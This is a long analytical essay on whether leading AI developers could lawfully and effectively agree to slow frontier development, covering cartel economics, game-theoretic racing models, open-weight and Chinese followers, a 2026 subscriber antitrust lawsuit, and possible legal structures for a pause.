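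The developer may invest too little in safety work, because its fees capture only part of what that work is worth to the agencies. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases this investment. But a very strict standard could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

These results are little help in deciding whether AI developers should merge, because they concern competition between a developer's customers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, whose victims mostly aren't the developer's customers and so have no fee to withhold. For everyday mistakes, a merger between developers could do harm, because a bank unhappy with one developer's model would have fewer others to switch to.

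### Power and mistakes in one company

A developer with monopoly profits could also afford to move faster, as Schumpeter's argument implies. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes this point about AI and adds that large developers might use their buying power to put pressure on chip suppliers and skilled staff. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources would also bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number they would make it safer too. Which effect matters more depends on whether the developer still has rivals.

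The same 2023 work points out that a model with more uses has more ways to go wrong. If every hospital and bank relied on one company's model, they would share its faults, and none could switch to a rival while the company fixed them.

Relying on one company's judgement has an advantage, though, if a single mistake could be fatal. Suppose each developer has a one-in-five chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 67%, compared with 20% for one. Having several developers is more useful for correctable mistakes, because outsiders can compare their models and notice when a developer has missed something.

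Concentration also gives a company political power. Like the beer monopolist, a company that alone controlled AGI would have a lot to lose from a tax or safety law and could spend heavily to fight it. It could decide which governments and businesses got its best models and on what terms. A government that depended on those models for defence would find it hard to punish the company. If the company's lead were as durable as the "decisive economic advantage" RAND describes, neither new policy nor competition alone would let rivals catch up, so a government that regretted allowing the merger might be unable to restore competition.

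In the race example, merging the two developers into one reduced the chance of disaster by 7.6 percentage points. If permanent domination by one company would be half as bad as a disaster, the merger would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of domination by less than about 15 points. The increase might be smaller than it first appears, because a race between two developers could also end with one of them dominating.

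## When rival AI developers would slow down together

Two developers that would both rather go slower could agree on a pace without merging. Staying separate would avoid leaving one company in control of AGI. The usual objection is that such agreements don't last, because each member gains by breaking them and outsiders supply what the members hold back.

### Why cartels break down

Suppose two brewers form a cartel. Each sells 2 beers at $6 and makes a profit of $8. If one of them secretly sells a third beer, the price falls to $5. The cheat's profit rises to $9 and the loyal brewer's falls to $6.

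The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret cheating would undermine most cartels. Later theorists replied that firms can deter cheating if they deal with each other repeatedly. If the loyal brewer finds out and goes back to competing, each brewer makes $7.11 per period from then on. The cheat gains $1 once and loses 89 cents in every later period, so cheating pays only for a brewer that cares little about the future. The temptation grows with the number of members. In a cartel of ten brewers, each makes $1.60, and one could triple that by cheating.

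Outsiders are a separate problem. If the two brewers keep selling 4 beers between them, a newcomer makes the most profit by selling 2. The price drops to $4 and the cartel's profit halves. People then buy 6 beers in total, more than the 5.3 the two brewers would have sold as rivals.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels and finds that they last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. The samples aren't random, since some include only cartels that prosecutors caught. Cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but more often they end because new competitors enter or because members can't agree on new terms when conditions change.

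Successful cartels focus on monitoring their members, for example by selling through a joint agency or having members report their sales to a third party. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of how long cartels last, finds that cartels that retaliate against suspected cheats are more likely to break up.

A pact to slow AI would face all of these problems. Members could train models in secret, and they would have to keep agreeing on a safe pace as the evidence changed. But AI developers may have a reason to comply that brewers lack.

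### A disaster that ends both firms' profits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing at full speed). Its capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than a racing firm's progress but faster than a paused firm's.

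A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. The chance of one per unit of time then stays the same or rises as that firm's capability increases further. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls as its rival's capability grows, at rate β. The model assumes α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance equally.

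Take a year as the unit of time, and let g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. If both firms race, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as safety does, profits grow half as fast, at 0.1. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth, and it is worthwhile only if the danger takes away less than that. In general, joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when:

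effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A hazard is the rate at which a disaster strikes, given that it hasn't yet. The real hazard may rise during a race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the actual one. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits and λ is the effective hazard, the two plans are worth these multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

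racing together = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing together = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

In the example, the two are equal when λ is 0.1, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster a year. If racing carried a 10% chance of disaster spread over a decade, the hazard would be only about 0.01 a year, and these firms would race. The values of α and β are invented, though, and nobody has estimated them for real developers. If both were half as large, the hazard needed to make the firms slow down together would also be half as large.

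### Three levels of danger

Whether pacing pays more than racing is only part of the question, because a firm controls just its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh look for plans that neither firm would want to abandon alone, and find three regions. With a discount rate of 0.3, the example gives:

| Effective hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the firms can settle on |
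|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

Below 0.1, rival firms cannot sustain an agreement to pace forever. A firm that starts level with its rival can race and earn at least the racing value whatever the rival does, which is more than it would earn by pacing.

Between 0.1 and 0.25, both firms would prefer to slow down, but each does so only if it expects the other to. A firm that slows down against a rival that always races gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that tried this would lose about 1.5% of its value. Talking to each other could help in this range, since the firms may be stuck in a race that neither wants.

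The upper limit on the hazard is (1 − g)α, or 0.25 here. A firm that is ahead can hold its capability at the threshold until its rival catches up, and no disaster can happen in the meantime. The rival advances either way, so by slowing, the leader gives up only the growth from its own progress, 0.25 a year. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does, and permanent racing by both is not stable.

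Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.04. Patience also helps if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

Firms that would pace from the threshold won't necessarily stop if they are already well past it. Suppose the two firms are level and the hazard is 0.15 a year at any height above the threshold. They pause only if safety would catch up within about a year. Otherwise they keep racing, because the growth they would give up and the danger they would face while waiting outweigh the benefit. At a hazard of 0.30, they would wait up to 2.3 years. So if AI capability is already many years ahead of safety, as some of those most worried about AI believe, this model gives little reason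 to expect developers to stop by themselves.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

The firms in this model can see each other's progress, and some of their restraint depends on it. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever once the other stops. A brewer's secret sales eventually show up in the price of beer, but rivals may not be able to detect an AI system that a developer trains and keeps inside the company until its release.

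Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Only once a model is deployed can rivals see it, and only then does it earn money and create danger. A firm can now race for the length of the delay before its rival notices. By then it has a lead the rival can't close, because neither firm can exceed its maximum speed.

If the hazard is too low for pacing in the first place, the delay makes no difference. If it is above the upper limit, pacing survives any delay. In between, pacing holds only up to a certain delay, which depends heavily on the danger. For the firms in the example, again with a constant hazard above the threshold, the paper's formula gives:

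| Effective hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |

A firm can therefore gain by committing to show its rival what it has built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside the companies and track their unreleased models. The longest-lived cartels did something similar when they reported their sales to a third party.

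On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry's most formal agreement so far. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model of racing developers, more safety work alone makes them race harder. Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but also raises the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The accord's audits could be more useful if auditors also told each company how advanced its rivals' unreleased models were.

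Gan is also more pessimistic about voluntary pledges. In his model, a developer that had agreed to the pace that suits the whole industry would gain by speeding up. If only one developer slows, its rivals follow only partly, if at all, so the industry gets a fraction of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring. His results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because his developers each choose one research share and stick to it, so they can't respond to a cheat, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment. Real companies are somewhere in between, because they can redirect chips quickly but need time to learn what a rival is doing.

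### How this differs from a price cartel

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint progress makes both AI firms richer, so fear of disaster is their only reason to slow down. Without that risk, both would want to race, and so would a company that owned them both. If such firms agreed on a slower pace, their agreement would be evidence that they thought the danger was real. A cartel of brewers, by contrast, would restrict output even if beer were harmless.

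That inference depends on α being larger than β. Suppose a rival's progress hurts a firm more than the firm's own progress helps it, perhaps because competition passes most of the benefit of better models on to customers. Both firms would then gain by slowing down together even if AI were perfectly safe, and the pact would be an ordinary cartel. The model also leaves out the cost of development, which a joint pause would save whether or not it made anyone safer. An outsider who sees developers agree to slow down can't tell from the agreement alone why they did it.

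The firms also consider only their own losses. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, the two firms in the example choose to race because racing makes each better off by 1.7 years of current profit. If each makes $10 billion a year, together they gain about $33 billion. A disaster that cost the public $233 billion would cancel that gain (discounting the loss at the same rate and ignoring what customers gain from faster progress). The firms would still race if the disaster cost the public $20 trillion. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they took some of the public's losses into account.

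When firms pace from the threshold, they pose no danger to the public, so their indifference to the public's safety does no harm. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is constant and firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. The example with a hazard of 0.15 meets these conditions. An agreement could therefore benefit both developers and still run risks that the public would reject.

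### How far behind the outsiders are

The analysis so far has included only two firms, both able to join the pact. Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might stay out of an American agreement. The two groups overlap a good deal.

Measurements of the gap differ. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its general capability index between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October for hacking skills, which matter more for safety. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The figure from private tests is probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

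The gap between Chinese and American AI also changes quickly. In May, Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important tests (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on copying.

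A model several months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers gave an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Catching up costs much less than leading. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-5. It scored almost as well on Epoch's index less than six months later. (The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes the cost of experiments.)

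Followers save money partly by training on the answers of a leader's model, a practice loosely called distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the computing power they need several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese companies face. Followers also have to rediscover how a new method works and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leaders keep advancing.

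Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on copying. US agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this isn't the only explanation for their progress. The newsletter Interconnects argues that copying played at most a small part in Kimi K3. This dispute matters more for a pact among the leading developers than exactly how many months behind the Chinese companies are.

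### When slower leaders also slow their followers

Suppose the leaders advance one step a month, and consider two possible followers. Each makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. Both are eight months behind, so from outside they look the same. If the leaders slow down, they behave very differently:

| | Mostly copies | Mostly does its own research |
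|---|---|---|
| Own research, steps a month | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of the gap closed by copying each month | 10% | 2.5% |
| If the leaders slow to half speed | Slows to half speed too, and ends up six months behind | Overtakes after about 20 months |
| If the leaders stop | Catches up after about 16 months | Catches up after about 9 months |

The follower that copies the leaders slows down when they do because it has less to copy. It stays behind them as long as they move faster than the 0.2 steps a month it can manage through its own research. In that case, a pact among the leaders slows the follower as well. The second follower depends little on the leaders, so if they slow down, the main effect is that it overtakes them.

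Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds a more detailed version in which the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Without copying, it would take about 20 months by his formula. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The scenario is invented, but these figures suggest that a leader with a six-month lead could pause for more than six months without losing it.

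A follower needs access to a leader's model to train on its answers, so holding back a release makes copying harder even if the leader's research continues. If the leader pauses research instead, it produces no new ideas to copy, but followers can keep learning from the models already on sale.

Raising prices would be worse than either. Axios reports that businesses were already turning to open-weight models because flagship models were too expensive, and that the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. A cartel that charged more would lose customers and revenue to the developers behind it. A pause that moved computing power from research to serving customers would probably win customers and revenue from those developers, because the leaders could serve more customers at lower prices.

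A pause can still help even if a follower catches up. Suppose that only the first developer to take a dangerous step runs a risk, that the leaders' risk is 10% today, and that a year's pause would cut it to 6%. If the follower is no more careless than the leaders are now, its risk is at most 10%, and the pause can't make things worse. If the follower's risk is 20%, the pause helps only if the chance that the follower takes the step first is below about 29%. The case of the riskier follower resembles the oil market, where production moved from OPEC to dirtier fields elsewhere.

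How leaders slow down also affects the danger from a follower that keeps racing. Gan tests a cap on each month's risk and a rule that requires a developer to do its research with older models. Both lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid this.

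### Bringing the followers in

The other way to deal with outsiders is to include them. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a leading American developer that expected China to race regardless would slow down only at the higher danger threshold, 0.25 a year in the example. If it expected China to slow down too once it had caught up, a danger of 0.1 a year could be enough.

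Governments would have to check each other, and Gan argues that this gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Suppose both countries stop with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts at once, it needs 12 months to match the models the leader had when the pause began, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. But because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the same secret project would take less than six months if it started two years later.

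The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring a country needs to deter cheating, and the more that monitoring costs. A voluntary agreement stops being possible when the cost exceeds what either country gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. At the original monitoring cost, the pause can last about 25 months if both countries verifiably spend it on safety research, because continuing is then worth more to each of them.

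The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Under its plan, both countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Based on Gan's numbers, a five-year pause like this would need far cheaper monitoring or a way to stop the stock of chips from growing.

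## Whether antitrust law could accept the argument

Unlike a pause negotiated by the United States and China, a pause negotiated by Anthropic and OpenAI would be a deal between rival companies, and American antitrust law prohibits most deals in which rivals promise to produce less. The second-best argument could protect the companies only if a court may excuse a restraint on trade because lower output prevents external harm. Some legal scholars think courts should be able to do this, but the Supreme Court's decisions strongly suggest that they cannot. AI subscribers have now brought a case that may test those decisions.

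### A defence based on market failure

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Neither section contains a rule on whether judges should count harm to outsiders, such as harm from smoke or drunk driving.

In "Achieving Efficiency Through Collusion" (1993), Christopher Leslie proposed letting rivals defend an agreement by showing that it corrected a market failure. A market failure is a flaw, such as an external harm, that keeps competition from producing the best outcome. Hammer outlined a defence that would cover mergers as well. The plaintiff would first make an ordinary antitrust case, and the defendants would then have to prove four things:

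- Their conduct responds to an identifiable market failure.
- It raises total surplus.
- It will not substantially hamper later efforts to deal with the market failure itself.
- No less restrictive course of action, consistent with antitrust law, would achieve the same gain.

These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose two brewers agree to sell 4 beers instead of 5.3, and each beer does $4 of harm. Their cartel raises total surplus by 89 cents, so they meet the first two conditions. The third is harder, because a joint profit of $16 gives them a reason to fight a beer tax. If they could have agreed to take care instead, they fail the fourth, because that agreement would have raised total surplus by $10 and left them competing on price. Oil producers would meet the fourth condition more easily, because they can do little to make a barrel cleaner.

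AI developers would probably be unable to meet the second condition. They would have to prove that a pause does more good than harm. That depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

Hammer thinks courts could handle such cases. His defence resembles the economist Oliver Williamson's earlier proposal to let merging companies set cost savings against higher prices. He also argues that judges who balance "procompetitive" and "anticompetitive" effects are sometimes weighing total welfare without admitting it. But he accepts that most judges and scholars would reject the defence, and says he only aims to make arguing for it "intellectually respectable". He suggests starting with enforcement officials, who could consider external harm when they choose which cases to bring.

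### Benefits the Supreme Court has refused to weigh

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two of Philadelphia's largest banks wanted to merge. They argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans and would help the local economy. The Supreme Court ruled that a merger which may substantially lessen competition is unlawful even if it benefits society overall. The Court said that weighing such benefits was "beyond the ordinary limits of judicial competence" and that Congress had already made the choice.

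The closest precedent for an AI pause is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. This was partly an argument about external harm, since most people who cross a bridge didn't hire the engineer who designed it.

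The justices rejected the argument without deciding whether the society was right about safety. They called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that courts would listen to an argument that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, but allows that they might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A pause could also be narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered simple jobs as well as risky ones, because developers could limit it to models that fail a safety test. But the Court has not relaxed its position since 1978. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about benefits for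 college athletes, it said that it had "regularly refused" to make exceptions for restraints that serve other social goals.

Courts might refuse to consider any justification for an agreement to pause. They judge most agreements between rivals under the "rule of reason", which means weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that such agreements are very likely to be anticompetitive.

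That reasoning is weaker for a harmful product. A beer cartel is as likely as any other to raise prices, but society may still be better off. The *per se* rule gives the brewers no chance to show this in court.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the college sports association escaped the *per se* rule but still lost. It escaped the rule because teams can't have a league without agreeing on some things. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build a model without its rivals' consent.

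### Lower output and lower welfare

Lawyers often treat output as a measure of welfare. In *The Output-Welfare Fallacy*, Newman (2022) argues that this is a mistake at the core of modern antitrust. He traces it to Robert Bork and other Chicago School scholars, who held that the law should prohibit practices that restrict output and allow the rest. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the government challenged the company's rules against shops steering customers towards cheaper cards. Five of the nine justices required the government to show that the rules had reduced output. Newman points to evidence that the rules had raised the price of almost everything sold in American shops.

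Newman lists many ways output and welfare can move in opposite directions. For example, companies can shift costs onto other people. A seller can also charge each buyer the most that buyer will pay, which keeps output high but leaves buyers no gain. Newman concludes that plaintiffs shouldn't have to prove that output fell, and defendants shouldn't have to prove that it rose.

This would remove one obstacle to the second-best defence, which always involves lower output. But Newman assumes that the law's purpose is to protect consumers, and a beer monopoly fails that test too. Drinkers lose $24 of their gains, and even if they suffered all the harm from drunk driving, the monopoly would spare them only $16 of it.

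A pause in AI development might pass, because a catastrophe would also hit subscribers. Suppose a pause delays improvements worth $200 to each subscriber and reduces each one's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 0.01 percentage points. If we value a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the lower risk is worth $1,000 to each subscriber. On these invented figures, the pause benefits consumers as well as outsiders. That probably wouldn't be enough in court, since the engineers lost even though their clients also stood to gain from safer buildings.

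### Officials who don't sue and buyers who do

Hemel's proposal avoids the courts by relying on officials' discretion, as Hammer suggests. But when officials decline to sue, private plaintiffs still can.

Private lawsuits rarely block mergers, so this gap matters little for beer mergers. It matters much more for agreements between rivals, because buyers can sue for three times their losses. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can bring their own cases regardless of what federal officials decide. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against a pause even if they expected to win, because the litigation could last for years.

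### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Felstead wrote in June, after the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The July statement by AI company employees carried less legal risk because they asked the government to act.

In September the companies' leaders took up the discussion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer understood alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed indefinitely, and that he expected voluntary slowdowns. The source for both statements is *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by the AI model ChatGPT-5.6.

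Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

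Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) describes this sequence as central to the case that followed, in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

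On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They say this makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they are asking for triple damages and an order that the companies stop.

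The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

According to Stan, the complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to who would be in control. He told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

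The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or for an antitrust exemption. Hetzscholdt also reads the complaint as leaving each company free to slow down by itself. That would fit the law, because section 1 applies only to agreements. If Anthropic delayed a model on its own judgement, its subscribers would lose just as much, but they would have no claim under section 1.

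The subscribers' first difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for rivals to behave alike, since each may have reached the same decision independently. The subscribers have more evidence than that, including Lehane's confirmation and an alleged working group that had been meeting since July. But the companies could have discussed tests and security incidents without agreeing to slow down. The evidence also seems weaker against SpaceXAI, which Lehane didn't name.

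The plaintiffs would also have difficulty showing a loss. They sued six days after the essay appeared, and would have to show how much better the models would have become without the alleged agreement. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, citing its own safety concerns, so a September agreement could not have caused every delay in 2026.

If the plaintiffs win, the court will count only their losses, whereas an economist would also count the benefit to outsiders. Suppose that 20 million subscribers each lose $1 a month for a year because their models improve more slowly. They lose $240 million in total, and the companies owe them three times that, $720 million. The companies would owe the same amount even if the slowdown also spared outsiders $10 billion of expected harm.

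The second-best argument would also be an awkward defence for the companies, because they would have to stop denying that they had agreed to slow down and argue instead that the agreement did more good than harm.

The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not certified the case as a class action as of 3 October.

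### Forms of pause that might be lawful

Some lawyers have looked for ways to slow down that would survive such a lawsuit. Felstead starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety standards. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

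| How the pause works | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a bare limit on output |
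| A statute requires developers to stop at set danger thresholds | Largely absent |

A pause needs commitments, monitoring and penalties to work, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement exists. A secret, vague understanding would be harder to prove but much easier to cheat on.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down on its own when the danger is very high, and antitrust law allows this. At moderate levels of danger, each firm slows down only if it expects the other to. The law therefore hinders a slowdown most at moderate levels of danger, where an agreement would make the most difference.

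Even without an agreement, each firm might still watch its rival and match its pace, and under *Twombly* that alone would not prove a conspiracy. But firms can't match unreleased models that they can't see. The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest would solve that problem, though they would also give a plaintiff evidence of coordination.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked for a waiver for safety conversations. Developers can probably discuss test methods or warn each other about security flaws without one, as long as they don't use the discussions to fix prices or output. The serious legal risk comes from agreeing to slow down, and a waiver for conversations alone wouldn't remove that risk.

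The Justice Department can grant a waiver by promising not to sue, but only Congress can take away the right of subscribers and states to sue. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", so even a promise from his officials looks uncertain.

Felstead would like the Justice Department and the FTC to explain in new guidelines when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Guidelines would give companies some reassurance, though courts don't have to follow them.

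Congress could go further, as it did with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under that act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Judges must also assess the venture under the rule of reason. A joint project to develop safety tests might qualify, but a promise to stop building better models probably wouldn't. Congress could write a similar law for pauses, with conditions on who can trigger them and when they end.

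*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. There are good reasons for suspicion. The cigarette companies also asked for antitrust immunity in the name of public health, and the FTC expected them to keep most of the extra revenue as profit. AI developers that stopped racing would save a lot of money on training, whether or not the pause made anyone safer. Altman's remark that OpenAI needn't wait also makes an exemption look less necessary.

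But "ruse" is a claim about motives, and the public record doesn't establish them. Hetzscholdt's article cites a report in *WIRED* that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could break antitrust law. A company might ask that because it wants cover for a cartel, or because its lawyers are worried about the precedent in *Professional Engineers*. Felstead supports some protection for safety work but opposes a general exemption, because AI is already a concentrated industry and rivals could use the exemption to collude in ordinary ways. A narrow exemption would be useful whichever motive the companies have, as long as it didn't let them discuss prices or decide for themselves how long a pause should last.

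### When the government sets the pace

The legal position changes if the government orders the slowdown. As Felstead explains, a company that obeys a binding statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Companies may also lobby for such a statute together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers.

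Informal government approval does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't followed the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. An AI slowdown agreed at a White House meeting could lack immunity for the same reason.

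State governments can also authorize restraints. *Parker v. Brown* (1943) concerned a California programme that kept much of the raisin crop off the ordinary market to raise the price. The justices assumed it would have been illegal as a private agreement, but upheld it because the state had imposed it. In a 1980 case about wine prices, the Court added that a private pricing scheme qualifies for this protection only if the state actively supervises it.

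Government direction also has economic advantages. A government can count everyone's losses, while companies that choose their own pace consider only their own. In the example of the race to AGI, a planner who counted everyone's losses would accept far less danger than a single company would. A government can also bind domestic developers that would have refused to join a pact, and punish those that cheat. It cannot do this to foreign rivals unless their governments cooperate.

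A government can also target the danger without raising prices, by limiting risky training and requiring safety tests while companies keep competing for subscribers. In the beer market, requiring care while sellers kept competing was far better than an unregulated monopoly.

An antitrust exemption without such rules would be a much weaker substitute, because the companies would still decide how much restraint suited them. The case for it is therefore strongest when the government is unwilling to regulate AI but willing to let companies slow down together, and when there is good evidence that they would use the permission to reduce danger.

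A restraint ordered by the government can still be bad for society. California's raisin programme was meant to support growers' incomes, not to reduce harm to outsiders. Connecticut's liquor law produced markups that bore little relation to the harm from drinking. A law that slowed AI could likewise protect the leading developers from newcomers, and obeying it would still be legal.
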